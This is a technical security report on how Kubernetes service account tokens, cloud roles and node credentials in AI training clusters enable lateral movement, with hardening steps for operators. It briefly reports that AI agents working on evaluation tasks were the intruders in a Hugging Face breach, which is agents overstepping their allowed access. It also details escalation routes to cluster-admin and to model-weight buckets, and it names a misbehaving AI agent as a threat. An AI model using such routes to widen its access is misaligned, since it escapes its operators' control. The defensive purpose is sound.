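# Kubernetes service account tokens and cloud workload identity as routes for lateral movement in AI training clusters

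## How a training job gets its identities

Kubernetes is software that runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. Many AI developers train their models on it. A program on the cluster often has to prove its identity, both to the cluster and to the cloud account that hosts it, so Kubernetes and the cloud provider give the program credentials automatically. Anyone who takes over the program can use those credentials.

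Using a training job's credentials to move from one compromised system to others is a form of lateral movement. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, distinguishes two ways of doing this. An intruder can install remote-access tools, or can use legitimate credentials with the tools already present, which may be stealthier. The second method suits training clusters because the credentials are often already inside the compromised program.

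Kubernetes clusters for AI training are large. OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) described the infrastructure behind GPT-3 and DALL·E. AWS said in *Amazon EKS enables ultra scale AI/ML workloads* that EKS, its managed Kubernetes service, supports up to 100,000 machines per cluster, and named Anthropic and Amazon's own model team as users. According to *System architecture*, Lockwood's notes on AI supercomputers, some developers instead train with Slurm, a job scheduler used in scientific computing, and keep Kubernetes for serving finished models.

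### From submission to running pods

A distributed training job starts as a training script and a manifest, a text file that states how many GPUs the job needs and which script to run. In the sequence Lockwood describes, the script calls Ray, a framework that spreads a Python program over many machines, and the researcher submits the manifest to the cluster.

The manifest arrives at the API server, which handles every request to read or change the state of the cluster. The API server is part of the control plane, the set of services that control what runs in the cluster and store its state. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the control plane also includes etcd, a database that holds all of the API server's data, and a scheduler. The job belongs to a namespace, a named division of the cluster that operators typically assign to a team or project.

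Kueue, a queueing add-on, holds the job back until enough GPUs are free. Another add-on, KubeRay, then creates the job's pods. A pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs, is one or more containers that share a network address and an identity. The scheduler assigns each pod to a node, which is a physical or virtual machine, and an agent on that node called the kubelet starts the containers. One pod, the head of the job, registers the worker pods and runs the script.

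Microsoft AI (2026) used this combination of Kubernetes, Kueue and Ray for its model MAI-Thinking-1, and pre-trained the underlying base model on about 8,000 GPUs in a single logical cluster. Its reinforcement learning jobs include different workers for updating the model, generating answers with it and routing requests. OpenAI wrote in 2021 that a new job could create many hundreds of pods at once. Pods created from one template normally share one identity, so an intruder who wants that identity can look for it in any of hundreds of pods.

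### The service account

That first identity is a service account, a Kubernetes identity for software rather than for a person. The Kubernetes documentation page *Service Accounts* describes how a pod gets one. Each service account belongs to a namespace, and a pod's specification can name the account to use. If it names none, Kubernetes assigns the account called "default" that exists in every namespace. Kubernetes also places a service account token in the pod's file system, unless someone has turned off token mounting. The token is a signed text credential that proves to the API server which service account is calling.

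Role-based access control (RBAC) determines what the service account may do. A role lists permitted actions on types of object, such as reading jobs or creating pods, and a binding grants that role to an identity. Some roles cover a single namespace and others the whole cluster. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* states that permissions are purely additive and that there are no deny rules. An administrator therefore cannot cancel a broad binding by adding a narrower one.

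With RBAC on, the default service account can do almost nothing except list the APIs that the API server offers. Programs that need to do more can use custom accounts. Examples in the Kubernetes documentation include reading sensitive configuration, watching objects in another namespace and proving identity to an outside service.

A training pod needs few Kubernetes permissions. In OpenAI's 2021 clusters, a job's pods communicated with each other directly and looked up the other members only once, at the start. The KubeRay operator creates pods from a pod of its own, so the workers do not need permission to create them. If a training job's service account has broad permissions in the cluster, the most likely explanation is that someone assigned it a broad role for convenience.

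### The first checkpoint and the cloud role

During training, the job has to save regular checkpoints because hardware fails often. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights, usually with the other state that the run needs to continue. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operational study of a 63-node cluster, cites 419 interruptions in 54 days on a 16,000-GPU system, or about one every three hours. Even with regular checkpoints, Microsoft AI spent 6.5 hours of its pre-training run repeating steps lost to failures.

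A training job's own code generally saves its checkpoints. According to Alauda's *Checkpointing and Resuming TrainJobs*, a guide to the training tool Kubeflow Trainer, the tool restarts failed pods and provides storage that outlives them, while the training script must write the checkpoints and, after a restart, find and load the newest one. The script therefore needs both read and write access to the checkpoints. It also needs a credential that works unattended, so that a job that fails overnight can resume without waiting for a researcher to log in.

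Large jobs usually save to a bucket in cloud object storage. The service account doesn't give access to the bucket by itself, because the bucket belongs to a cloud account with a separate system of permissions. With workload identity federation, the cloud provider accepts the cluster's token as proof of identity and returns cloud credentials. These credentials give the job its second identity, a cloud role, which is a set of permissions in the cloud account that a program can take on for a limited time.

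Ray's guide to checkpointing on Google Cloud describes a short setup. The operator creates a bucket and a service account for the training job, then grants that account a storage role on the bucket. The job can then mount the bucket and use it like a folder. AWS and Azure have their own versions of federation. Wiz's *Lateral movement risks in the cloud and how to prevent them* recommends all three providers' versions over letting pods use the permissions of the machine they run on, because an operator can give each service account only the permissions its pods need. It also warns that anyone who compromises a pod can use that pod's cloud permissions.

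Some jobs use stored credentials instead of federation. In Red Hat's *Configuring model checkpointing for distributed training with Kubeflow Trainer V2*, the operator puts the storage credentials in a Kubernetes secret, an object for sensitive values, and the software passes them to the training pods as environment variables. Wiz objects to keeping long-term cloud keys in such secrets because they stay valid until someone revokes them. An intruder in the pod can access the storage bucket through either federation or stored credentials, but a copied long-term key still works after the job ends.

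### The node role

The third identity belongs to the machine, or node. A node needs its own access to the cloud account, so the provider attaches a cloud role to it, referred to here as the node role. On EKS, according to Wiz, the node must look up the machines and networks around it, download container images from a registry and manage network addresses. Software on the node gets the role's credentials from the instance metadata service, which it reaches at a local address.

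The node role is not meant for the training job, but the job's pod runs on the same machine and can send requests to the same address unless something blocks them. Large training clusters can make this easier by using host networking, in which pods share the node's network connection instead of having their own. Microsoft AI's pods use it to avoid overhead. One of the barriers that Wiz recommends on AWS works only when pods have their own network. Other barriers exist, so these pods may still be unable to obtain node credentials.

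The three identities differ in who accepts them and in how many other programs share them.

| Identity | Belongs to | Accepted by | Who else can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service account | The pod, through its specification | The API server, and outside services that trust the cluster | Every pod that runs under the same account |
| Cloud role through federation | The service account | Cloud services such as storage | Every pod that runs under the same account |
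| Node role | The machine | Cloud services such as the image registry | Software on every node with the same role, including any pod that can reach the metadata service |

Not every job has all three identities. A cluster in a private data centre may have no node role, and a job that saves to a local file system may need no cloud role.

### What is particular to GPU training

On an ordinary cluster, a node runs many small pods from unrelated applications. OpenAI explained that a large training job, by contrast, runs most efficiently when it has all the hardware of each node to itself, so a single pod filled the node for many of OpenAI's workloads. This helps security because another team's job is rarely on the same node.

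The software that remains on the node is mostly infrastructure. A device plugin reports the GPUs to the kubelet, a storage driver connects buckets and disks, and monitoring agents watch for faults. OpenAI ran health checks continuously on every node. Microsoft AI wrote such readings to the cluster's own records, and controllers used them to take failing nodes out of service. These programs often need direct access to the hardware or the node's file system, and some need permission to change objects in the cluster. An intruder who breaks out of a training pod onto the node may therefore find few other programs there, but those programs may be highly privileged. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company named its storage driver's overly broad cluster role as one of the faults, according to Delinea's *Every credential was a read*.

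Operators can reduce this exposure by avoiding per-node agents that call the API server. OpenAI tried to do this because thousands of agents calling it at once can overwhelm the server, but an agent that never calls the API server also doesn't need a powerful service account.

The control plane, unlike the node, has many users. AWS promotes very large clusters partly as a way to run training, fine-tuning and inference in one environment, and says that Anthropic shifts capacity between uses in this way. A takeover of such a cluster's control plane would affect far more than the job where the attack began.

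Training jobs also use code and data that many people can change. OpenAI called its workloads "ever-changing", with short-lived applications and developers who iterate quickly, and said its researchers pulled datasets and software packages from the internet. Both packages and datasets can bring code into a pod. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traced an intrusion at the company to a malicious dataset that ran code on a data-processing worker.

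In reinforcement learning, a training job may also run code written by the model. Microsoft AI, for example, scored its model's answers to competitive programming problems by running the code against test cases. Developers can confine such code to a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted programs. Unless the sandbox isolates it well, the code may be able to reach the job's credentials.

### The starting assumption and the two targets

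The rest of this report assumes that an attacker, or a misbehaving AI agent, already runs code inside one training pod. The intruder can read the pod's files and environment variables, open network connections from it and use any identity available there. At the start, the intruder has no administrator rights on the node, no credentials for other service accounts and no RBAC permissions that the pod lacks. The analysis is the same however the intruder got in.

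The assumption is realistic. According to the security company Elastic, the intruders at Hugging Face gained their first foothold in a production Kubernetes worker pod. OpenAI has acknowledged that the intruders were its own AI agents, which were trying to solve evaluation tasks. Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, saw suspicious activity related to possible service account token theft in 22% of cloud environments in 2025. That figure is based on warning signs in one vendor's telemetry, so the rate of confirmed theft is presumably lower. An attacker can also use a stolen token to reach the API server from outside the cluster, according to Microsoft's *Container service account*.

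One of the two most important targets is the checkpoint bucket, the cloud storage container where a training run saves its model weights. An intruder who can read the bucket can get the whole model, whereas a single pod's memory usually holds only a slice, because large jobs divide the model among many GPUs. An intruder with write access could also delete or alter the checkpoint from which the run will resume.

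The other target is the control plane. Its most powerful role, cluster-admin, permits every action in the cluster. An intruder who obtains it can start a pod under any service account and get that account's cloud role, including roles that grant access to other teams' buckets. The intruder may therefore be able to reach the weights of every run that saves its checkpoints through the cluster.

A job that saves its own checkpoints already has permission to read and write them, so an intruder in one of its pods may reach that run's weights with the first credential they find. Controls inside the cluster would record only a training job using its storage. Reaching another run's weights or the control plane takes a further permission: a broad RBAC binding, a cloud role that covers more than one bucket, or a node role that the pod can reach.

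## Checking which pods hold a token and how long it lasts

By default, Kubernetes puts the service account token at the same path in every Linux container, under `/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount`, so an intruder in a training pod can usually find it at once. A copied token may work for less than an hour, for up to a year or indefinitely, depending on the kind of token and the cluster's settings.

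### The fields of a token

A service account token is a JSON Web Token (JWT), which has a header, a payload and a signature. The payload is encoded but not encrypted, so anyone who holds the token can read it, but changing it would invalidate the signature. The payload below is an invented example for a worker in a pre-training run and follows the format in Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*.

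```json
{
  "iss": "https://cluster-a.example.com",
  "sub": "system:serviceaccount:pretrain:trainer",
  "aud": ["https://cluster-a.example.com"],
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "nbf": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1827651600,
  "jti": "5b0c7e52-3f1d-4a86-9d0e-71c2a4f0b913",
  "kubernetes.io": {
    "namespace": "pretrain",
    "serviceaccount": {
      "name": "trainer",
      "uid": "c41d90aa-6a57-4c1e-8f02-2be1f7a3d655"
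    },
    "pod": {
      "name": "run7-worker-0412",
      "uid": "08f3b6d1-92ce-4e7b-a5d4-6c90e1b7f238"
    },
    "node": {
      "name": "gpu-node-118",
      "uid": "e72a15c4-0b8d-49f6-b3a1-d5f86c20e947"
    },
    "warnafter": 1796119207
  }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The cluster that signed the token |
| `sub` (subject) | The service account, with its namespace |
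| `aud` (audience) | Who may accept the token; here the API server, which is the default |
| `iat`, `nbf` | When the API server issued the token and when it becomes valid: both 09:00 UTC on 1 December 2026 |
| `exp` (expiry) | When the token stops being valid: 365 days after issue |
| `warnafter` | When the program should already have switched to a newer token: 3,607 seconds after issue |
| `jti` (token identifier) | A random value unique to this token |
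| `serviceaccount`, `pod`, `node` | The account, the pod that holds the token and the machine it runs on, each with a unique identifier (UID) |

The UIDs matter because names can recur. If someone deletes a pod and creates another with the same name, the new pod has a different UID, and the old pod's token stops working.

According to Kubernetes' *KEP-4193*, the API server writes a token's identifier to the audit log, a record of requests to the cluster, when it issues the token and whenever someone uses it. An administrator who notices a strange request can therefore look up who asked for the token.

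The token's payload contains no permissions. The API server looks them up in its RBAC rules at each request, so changing a role affects existing tokens.

### How the API server checks a token

A program sends its token in a header of each request. Kubernetes lists five checks that the API server then makes:

1. It verifies the signature with the cluster's public keys.
2. It rejects the token if the expiry time has passed.
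3. It looks up the objects that the token refers to. For a pod's token, the pod must still exist with the same UID.
4. It confirms that the token's period of validity has begun.
5. It compares the token's audience with the audiences that the API server accepts.

None of these checks covers where the request comes from, so anyone who has the token can use it. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* explains that the API server doesn't verify the node name in pod tokens, so the name doesn't stop a copied token from working there. It is included so that other services can compare it with the machine calling them.

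Those other services can send a token to the API server for checking through the TokenReview interface, which also checks that the pod still exists. Or they can verify the signature and expiry themselves with the cluster's public keys, but then they will keep accepting a token until it expires, even if the pod no longer exists. Kubernetes recommends TokenReview for this reason.

### From permanent secrets to bound tokens

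Before version 1.22, Kubernetes normally gave pods a non-expiring token from a Kubernetes secret. *KEP-1205* (2019), a Kubernetes design proposal, described the problems with these tokens. They had no audience, so any service that received one could use it to impersonate the sender elsewhere. A stolen token worked for as long as the service account existed. And any component that could read a service account's secrets was at least as powerful as that account.

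The proposal introduced TokenRequest, an interface for requesting a token from the API server for a stated audience and period. The requester can also bind the token to an object such as a pod, which makes the token invalid once that object is deleted. The kubelet requests such a token for each pod on its node, writes it to a volume in the pod and replaces it before it expires.

| Change | Proposal | Beta | Stable |
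|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on request, with an audience and an expiry | KEP-1205 | v1.12 | v1.20 |
| Automatic mounting of these tokens instead of secrets | KEP-1205 | v1.21 | v1.22 |
| No more automatic creation of secret-based tokens | KEP-2799 | v1.24 | v1.26 |
| Removal of unused secret-based tokens that Kubernetes created | KEP-2799 | v1.29 | v1.30 |
| Token identifier | KEP-4193 | v1.30 | v1.32 |
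| Tokens bound directly to a node | KEP-4193 | v1.31 | v1.33 |

A token bound directly to a node stops working when someone deletes that node's object from the cluster. This binding is separate from the node name inside a pod's token, which became stable in v1.32 and is only informational. Since v1.33, Kubernetes by default lets the kubelet request tokens only for audiences that pods on its node already use, though an administrator can allow more.

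The current Kubernetes release is v1.37, from August 2026, and Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending November 29, 2026* (2026) lists v1.38 for 16 December. Pod certificates became stable in v1.37 (Kubernetes, 2026). They give a pod a private key and a certificate as another way to prove its identity, but operators have to set up a signer and opt each workload in. They don't replace the token that pods get automatically.

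According to the Kubernetes v1.36 documentation, the automatic service account token is bound to its pod, addressed to the API server and valid for an hour by default. But the API server has an option that extends the token's life, and the v1.35 reference, Kubernetes' *kube apiserver*, lists that option as on by default. An operator on any version can check the lifetime by decoding a token and subtracting `iat` from `exp`.

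### Why a one-hour token can last a year

When Kubernetes introduced expiring tokens, many programs read the token file only once, at startup, so their requests would have started to fail after an hour. To avoid this, the designers let the API server accept the tokens for longer during the transition.

Automatic mounting requests a token for 3,607 seconds, a period that other software is unlikely to request. When the API server receives a request for exactly that period, it issues a token valid for a year. It records the original deadline in `warnafter` and reports a lifetime of only 3,607 seconds to the kubelet. The kubelet therefore fetches a new token after 80% of that time, or about 48 minutes.

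Replacing a token doesn't cancel the old one. Over a three-week training run, the kubelet would fetch about 630 tokens for each pod, and each would remain valid while the pod existed. The API server's setting for maximum token lifetime doesn't apply to extended tokens.

Cloud providers handle token extension differently. AWS extends tokens to 90 days on EKS. Microsoft's *Create an OpenID Connect issuer on Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)* states that AKS turns the extension off starting with Kubernetes 1.30. Alibaba Cloud's *Resolve ServiceAccount token expiration issues in Kubernetes 1.22+*, updated in February 2026, still says tokens are valid for one year.

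Deleting the pod invalidates its token before it would otherwise expire. The API server rejects the token once the pod object is gone or 60 seconds after the deletion time recorded on the pod, whichever comes first. That recorded time is usually when the server accepted the delete request plus the pod's shutdown grace period.

The rule depends on whether the pod's object still exists in the API server, not on whether its containers are running. Finished training pods can remain in the cluster until they are deleted, for example so that researchers can read their logs. Their tokens presumably remain valid too, so operators should delete finished pods promptly.

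#### A worked example

Suppose the API server issued the token above at 09:00 on 1 December 2026. An intruder copies it at 09:30 and then loses access to the pod. The run finishes on 22 December, and an operator deletes the pod at 12:00 that day, with a 30-second grace period. The table shows when the API server would stop accepting the copy, and what would happen if nobody deleted the pod. The first row is a secret-based token for comparison.

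| Token that the intruder copied | Operator deletes the pod | Pod object remains |
|---|---|---|
| Secret-based token | No end date | No end date |
| Mounted token, extension off | 1 December 2026, 10:00:07 | 1 December 2026, 10:00:07 |
| Mounted token, 90-day extension | 22 December 2026, by 12:01:30 | 1 March 2027 |
| Mounted token, one-year extension | 22 December 2026, by 12:01:30 | 1 December 2027 |

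With the extension off, the copy works for about 30 minutes. With either extension, it works for three weeks, because the long run keeps the pod alive. A service that checks tokens without contacting the API server would accept the one-year token until December 2027 in both cases, if it accepts the token's audience.

A short token lifetime helps only after the intruder loses access to the pod. Until then, the intruder can read each new token as the kubelet writes it.

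People and programs with the right permission can also request tokens directly, without binding them to a pod, so deleting a pod has no effect on these tokens. The cluster doesn't store the tokens it issues, so administrators can't list them. The maximum-lifetime setting applies to these tokens, and operators should set it where they can. According to Red Hat's *Allow users to set apiServerArguments --service-account-max-token-expiration*, a feature request for the company's Kubernetes distribution OpenShift, the default maximum in OpenShift was 2^32 seconds, or about 136 years.

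#### Turning the extension off

The CIS Kubernetes Benchmark, a security checklist, recommends turning the extension off by setting `--service-account-extend-token-expiration` to `false`. The reason given in Trend Micro's copy of the item is that a lost or stolen credential could otherwise remain valid for a long time.

If an operator turns off extended token expiration too early, any program that doesn't reload its token will lose access to the API server about an hour after it starts. A test of a few minutes won't reveal the problem. Before the change, the operator should look for requests with the audit annotation `authentication.k8s.io/stale-token`, which marks the use of a token past its `warnafter` time. AWS gives an example of a log collector still using a token 48 days after that point. Updating the program's Kubernetes client library usually fixes the problem. The Python client,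 for instance, has reloaded tokens since version 12.0.0.

To verify the change, the operator can create a new pod and decode its token, which should expire 3,607 seconds after issue. Tokens issued before the change keep their original expiry, so the operator also needs to replace pods that were already running.

On a managed service, the provider usually controls this option. The operator can instead define a volume in the pod specification with a token lifetime of 3,600 seconds and mount it at the usual path. Kubernetes skips automatic mounting for containers that already have a volume there, and it doesn't extend tokens requested for 3,600 seconds. The volume must also include the cluster's certificate file and the namespace file, because client libraries may read them from that path.

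### List the pods that have tokens

The most reliable way to find which pods hold a token is to read each running pod's specification from the API server. When someone creates a pod, an admission controller in the API server adds the token volume to the specification, normally with a name that begins with `kube-api-access`. Checking only the automatic mounting settings can give the wrong answer, because a pod's setting overrides its service account's, and changing the service account doesn't affect existing pods.

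For each pod, the operator should record the service account, the audience and requested lifetime of every token volume, and the containers that mount it. The search should cover every volume with a `serviceAccountToken` source, whatever its name, and every volume or environment variable populated from a secret of type `kubernetes.io/service-account-token`.

Listing pods doesn't disrupt the cluster, but it can miss tokens. A training job that is queued or runs only at night may have no pods when the operator lists them, so the operator should also check job templates. Storage drivers can also request tokens for the pods they serve. These tokens don't appear among the pod's volumes, but the driver's configuration shows which audiences it requests.

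To verify the list, the operator can open a shell in a container from each kind of job and check whether the token file exists, without printing its contents. Printing them could leave a working token in a terminal log.

### Find leftover secret-based tokens

Upgrading a cluster doesn't remove all of its old tokens. Kubernetes' *KEP-2799* (2021) limited automatic clean-up to secrets that Kubernetes had created, that no pod mounts and that nobody has used for a set period, one year by default. Kubernetes first marks such a secret as invalid, then deletes it after a further year without use. It doesn't clean up tokens that an administrator created by hand unless someone has listed them in the service account's `secrets` field, which makes them look as if Kubernetes created them.

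An intruder can also keep an old token valid by using it, because the clean-up counts any successful use. A recent last-used date therefore doesn't prove that the token has a legitimate purpose.

The operator should list every secret of type `kubernetes.io/service-account-token` in all namespaces. The label `kubernetes.io/legacy-token-last-used` gives the date each token was last used. If the label is missing, Kubernetes has recorded no use of the token since it began tracking. The date tracking began is stored in a ConfigMap (an object for settings) in the `kube-system` namespace. For tokens still in use, the audit annotation `authentication.k8s.io/legacy-token` helps identify the program using them.

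Deleting one of these secrets immediately invalidates every copy of its token. This can break a deployment pipeline or monitoring system that runs outside the cluster and so won't appear in a list of pods. The operator should first move such programs to short-lived tokens from TokenRequest, then wait until the old token's date of last use stops changing. If a job runs once a month, the operator should wait at least a month.

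After the deletion, a new search should find only secrets that someone deliberately kept, each with a named owner. The metric `serviceaccount_legacy_tokens_total`, which counts uses of these tokens, should also stop rising. If it keeps rising, the operator has missed a token.

### Turn off automatic mounting

Most training workers don't need a token for the API server. Setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to `false` on a service account stops Kubernetes from adding the token to new pods that use the account. Operators can also set this on individual pods. The `default` account in each namespace is a sensible place to start. If someone deletes that account, Kubernetes creates a new one without the setting, and the operator has to apply it again.

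The change will break any program in the pod that calls the API server. In a Ray job, this might be an autoscaler that runs beside the head and requests more workers. The workers could start normally, and the failure might appear only when the job tries to add more. The operator can keep the token for the head and remove it from the workers by setting the option separately in each one's pod template.

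Existing pods keep their tokens until someone replaces the pods. For a long training run, the operator can wait to do this until the next planned restart from a checkpoint. The setting also leaves explicitly defined token volumes in place, including those with tokens for a cloud provider, so a job that uses federation can still reach its storage.

To verify the change, the operator should confirm that new pods have no `kube-api-access` volume and no token file at the usual path. The job should also run long enough to save a checkpoint and restart from it. Turning off mounting doesn't remove the service account's permissions, and anyone allowed to request a token for the account can still get one.

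### Give each workload its own service account

If several workloads share a service account, each has every permission that any of them needs, and their requests appear under the same name in the audit log. Separate accounts solve both problems. All the workers in one job can usually share an account, but a reinforcement learning job should have a separate one for pods that run code written by the model.

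Kubernetes doesn't allow changes to an existing pod's service account, so the operator has to change the template and create new pods. The new account must exist first, or the API server will reject the pods. The new account will also lack the old account's permissions and any link it had to a cloud role.

If a pod's specification doesn't include credentials for a private image registry, Kubernetes copies them from the pod's service account. Image downloads can therefore fail if a new account lacks those credentials. The problem is easy to overlook because nodes that already have the image might start the pod normally. Testing on a node that doesn't have the image makes the failure visible.

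The operator can check the result by grouping all running pods by namespace and service account. No training job should use the `default` service account, and each account should belong to one workload. Once the new pods work, the operator should remove permissions the old account no longer needs.

### Set an audience for each token

A pod sometimes has to prove its identity to another service, such as a store for passwords and keys. If it sends its ordinary token, that service, or anyone who compromises it, can use the token to call the API server as the pod. The pod should instead send a separate token whose audience is the receiving service. In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, the operator defines a volume in the pod specification that provides a two-hour token with the audience `vault`.

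The receiving service must check the token's audience, because a narrow audience gives no protection if the service accepts any token with a valid signature. Operators should also avoid giving one token several audiences, because each recipient could use it to impersonate the pod to the others.

If the audience is misspelt, the service will reject the pod's requests. A program that reads its token only at startup will fail when the token expires, because the one-year extension doesn't apply to a two-hour token. The program must therefore reload the file regularly. Kubernetes suggests that every five minutes is often good enough.

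Testing should include requests that ought to fail. The receiving service should accept the new token and reject the pod's ordinary one, and the API server should reject the new token. If the API server accepts it, the operator should check the server's `--api-audiences` setting, which may include the receiving service's audience by mistake. If the corrected list leaves out the audience in the pods' ordinary tokens, every program that relies on those tokens will lose access to the API server.

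## Judging what a stolen token can do inside the cluster

A stolen service account token gives an intruder whatever RBAC permissions the account has. The default permissions allow little more than listing the cluster's APIs. Some other permissions let the intruder reach cluster-admin in one or two steps, and a few of those look read-only.

### How permissions add up

A ClusterRole, unlike a Role, can cover objects that belong to no namespace, such as nodes. A RoleBinding grants a Role or a ClusterRole within a single namespace, while a ClusterRoleBinding grants a ClusterRole across the whole cluster. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a ClusterRole for reading secrets can therefore expose the secrets in one namespace or in all of them, depending on which binding an administrator uses.

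Bindings can grant permissions to groups as well as to individual accounts, so a service account can get permissions from bindings that don't list it. Every service account belongs to a group for its namespace, a group for all service accounts, and `system:authenticated`, which contains every caller whose identity the API server has verified. The table shows invented bindings for the `trainer` account from the earlier example.

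| Binding | Who receives it | What it grants | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoleBinding | `trainer` | Reading pods and jobs | `pretrain` |
| RoleBinding | All service accounts in `pretrain` | The built-in ClusterRole `edit` | `pretrain` |
| ClusterRoleBinding | `system:authenticated` | Reading job queues | Whole cluster |

The account has the permissions in all three rows, including `edit`, which allows reading secrets and running pods as any service account in the namespace. An administrator who searched only for the account's name would find just the first row and think the account harmless. Since RBAC has no deny rules, the only remedy is to remove or narrow the binding that grants `edit`.

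Software can create such group bindings without the administrator noticing. The security company ZeroPath found that the installer for OpenShift Pipelines, Red Hat's build and deployment tool, gave every authenticated user write access to the scheduling objects of Kueue, the queueing add-on described earlier. It did so even where nobody had enabled the feature that needed them. An intruder with any valid token could have disrupted other teams' jobs. *Guarding the gates* (McCune and Savla, 2026) searched more than 65,000 clusters for dangerous permissions granted to `system:authenticated` and to two identities that represent callers without credentials.

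### List the permissions of a training job's account

An administrator can ask the API server for an account's permissions, including those it gets through groups:

```
kubectl auth can-i --list --namespace pretrain \
  --as system:serviceaccount:pretrain:trainer
```

The query lists the token's permissions in one namespace plus any cluster-wide permissions, so the administrator has to repeat it for each namespace. The list may be incomplete if the cluster uses another authorisation system alongside RBAC.

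Dangerous entries are easy to miss in this output. The security researcher Graham Helton published the list for a test account with one added permission. It begins with about twenty lines of defaults, and the last line shows `get` on `nodes/proxy`, which is enough to run commands in other pods.

Tools such as rbac-police can check many accounts at once. It has about 20 default policies, each of which detects a different attack path (Palo Alto Networks, *Evaluate the RBAC permissions of serviceaccounts, pods and nodes in Kubernetes clusters*). But checking each rule separately isn't enough, because one permission can lead to another. Giordano (2026), in *Why your RBAC linter misses privilege escalation chains*, notes that the popular checker kube-linter catches wildcards, cluster-admin bindings and excessive access to secrets, but misses these indirect routes, which Giordano's tool kube-chainsaw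 looks for.

### Reading secrets and issuing tokens

Secrets can contain service account tokens, registry passwords and cloud keys. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that `list` and `watch` reveal the contents of secrets just as `get` does, because the response to a list request includes every value. A program granted `list` so that it can see the names of secrets can therefore read their values too.

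The access an intruder gains by reading secrets depends on what those secrets contain. A recently built cluster may have no token secrets for powerful accounts, while an older one may have several. An intruder who can also create secrets doesn't need to find an existing token, because Kubernetes will fill a new secret of the right type with a non-expiring token for any account in the same namespace. Reading every secret in the cluster can appear in the audit log as a single `list` request.

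Permission to `create` on `serviceaccounts/token` gives the same result more directly. Its holder can use TokenRequest to get a token for any service account within the permission's scope. If that scope includes `kube-system`, the namespace for the cluster's own components, administrators should treat the permission as equivalent to cluster-admin, because some of the accounts there can change roles. Administrators can limit the permission to named accounts. The audit log records who requested the token and for which account.

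### Why creating a pod is enough

RBAC checks whether the person or program submitting a pod may create pods in the namespace, but not whether they may use the service account named in the pod's specification. Anyone who can create a pod can therefore choose the most powerful account in the namespace, run their own code in the pod and read the token that Kubernetes puts there. They also get any cloud role linked to that account.

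The same applies to Deployments, Jobs and other objects from which Kubernetes creates pods. A new pod can also mount the namespace's secrets and storage volumes, even if its creator has no permission to read secrets. The Kubernetes documentation therefore advises administrators to consider boundaries within a namespace weak and to use separate namespaces for different levels of trust. A pod can't use an account from another namespace, so this separation works as long as the intruder can't create pods in other namespaces or take over a node.

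Admission rules give some protection because the API server applies them after RBAC has allowed a request, and they can reject a pod based on its contents. Kubernetes defines three Pod Security Standards (Privileged, Baseline and Restricted), and an administrator selects one by labelling the namespace. Baseline blocks the most direct routes from a pod to its node, such as privileged containers and volumes that expose the node's file system. Without such a rule, an intruder who can create pods may be able to take over a node and the credentials it holds.

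Training clusters often can't use Baseline unmodified because it forbids host networking, which Microsoft AI's training pods use. Labeling the namespace Privileged lets those jobs run but also removes every other restriction. A custom admission rule is safer because it can permit host networking and keep the other Baseline restrictions.

None of the three standards restricts which service account a pod uses. An administrator can write a separate rule to do that, such as one that rejects any pod in `pretrain` whose account isn't `trainer`. The rule should apply to the pods themselves, because in a training cluster a job controller often creates them on a researcher's behalf.

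Some permissions let an intruder get around these rules:

- Someone who can `patch` a namespace can change its label and select a weaker standard.
- Someone who can create PersistentVolumes, the objects that represent storage, can define one that points to a node's file system. The pod then refers only to a storage claim, which the standards allow.
- Someone who controls the configuration of admission webhooks, which are outside services that check or change new objects, can read those objects and may be able to alter them.

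The software that enforces the rules can also have flaws. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-122313* (2026) describes a flaw in Kyverno, a widely used admission engine, that lets tenants who should be confined to one namespace escalate their privileges. OffSeq rates its severity 9.4 out of 10 and advises upgrading to version 1.19.2. As of 5 November 2026, there was no known exploitation.

### Running commands in existing pods

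With `create` on `pods/exec`, an intruder can run commands in a pod that is already running and read its token and any mounted secrets. Admission rules for new pods don't prevent this, because the intruder doesn't create one. If the namespace contains only training workers, the intruder just gets more copies of the same identity, but if it also contains a job controller, they can get the controller's identity too.

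Before v1.35, `get` on `pods/exec` could be enough to run commands in a pod. Helton attributes this to `kubectl`'s switch to WebSocket for these sessions. A WebSocket connection opens with an HTTP GET request, which the API server treated as a read. Version 1.35 checks for `create` in every case. On older clusters, administrators should look for roles that grant either `get` or `create` on `pods/exec`.

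If the audit policy covers commands sent through the API server, the audit log records the caller, the pod and the command that opened the session.

### Changing bindings and impersonating others

Permission to edit roles or bindings is not normally enough to gain new privileges, because the API server blocks anyone from creating a role with more permissions than they have, or binding an account to such a role. The verbs `escalate` and `bind` exempt an account from these two checks, respectively. An intruder with `bind` on cluster roles and permission to create ClusterRoleBindings can make any account a cluster-admin.

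Few people grant `escalate` or `bind` by name. They are more likely to grant a wildcard, which covers both. A rule that allows all verbs on cluster roles therefore lets its holder write a role with any permissions. Similarly, a rule that allows all verbs on service accounts includes `impersonate`, which lets the holder send requests as any of those accounts without their tokens.

If a stolen token has permission to impersonate users or groups, an attacker can use it to act with their permissions. Members of the group `system:masters` bypass every RBAC check, so unrestricted permission to impersonate groups is equivalent to cluster-admin. The audit log records both the real caller and the impersonated identity.

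A less obvious route uses certificates. Kubernetes warns that someone who can both request and approve API client certificates can create one in the name of a system component. They can then use it to call the API server as that component.

### The dispute over proxy access to nodes

The kubelet on each node has its own API. Monitoring software often has the `get` permission on `nodes/proxy` so it can read metrics and logs from this API. Helton showed on Kubernetes v1.34 and v1.35 that this permission also lets its holder run commands in any pod on a node whose kubelet they can reach.

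The cause is similar to that of the `pods/exec` problem. The kubelet uses the HTTP method of the first request to choose which permission to check. A WebSocket connection starts with a GET, so the kubelet checks for `get` and makes no further check before running the command. The kubelet also has no separate permission for running commands, so it checks these requests against the general `nodes/proxy` permission.

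From there, an intruder can collect the tokens of other pods. On a cluster whose control plane runs in pods on reachable nodes, they may reach etcd or the API server directly. On a managed service, where the provider usually runs the control plane elsewhere, they would more likely use a powerful account on a worker node.
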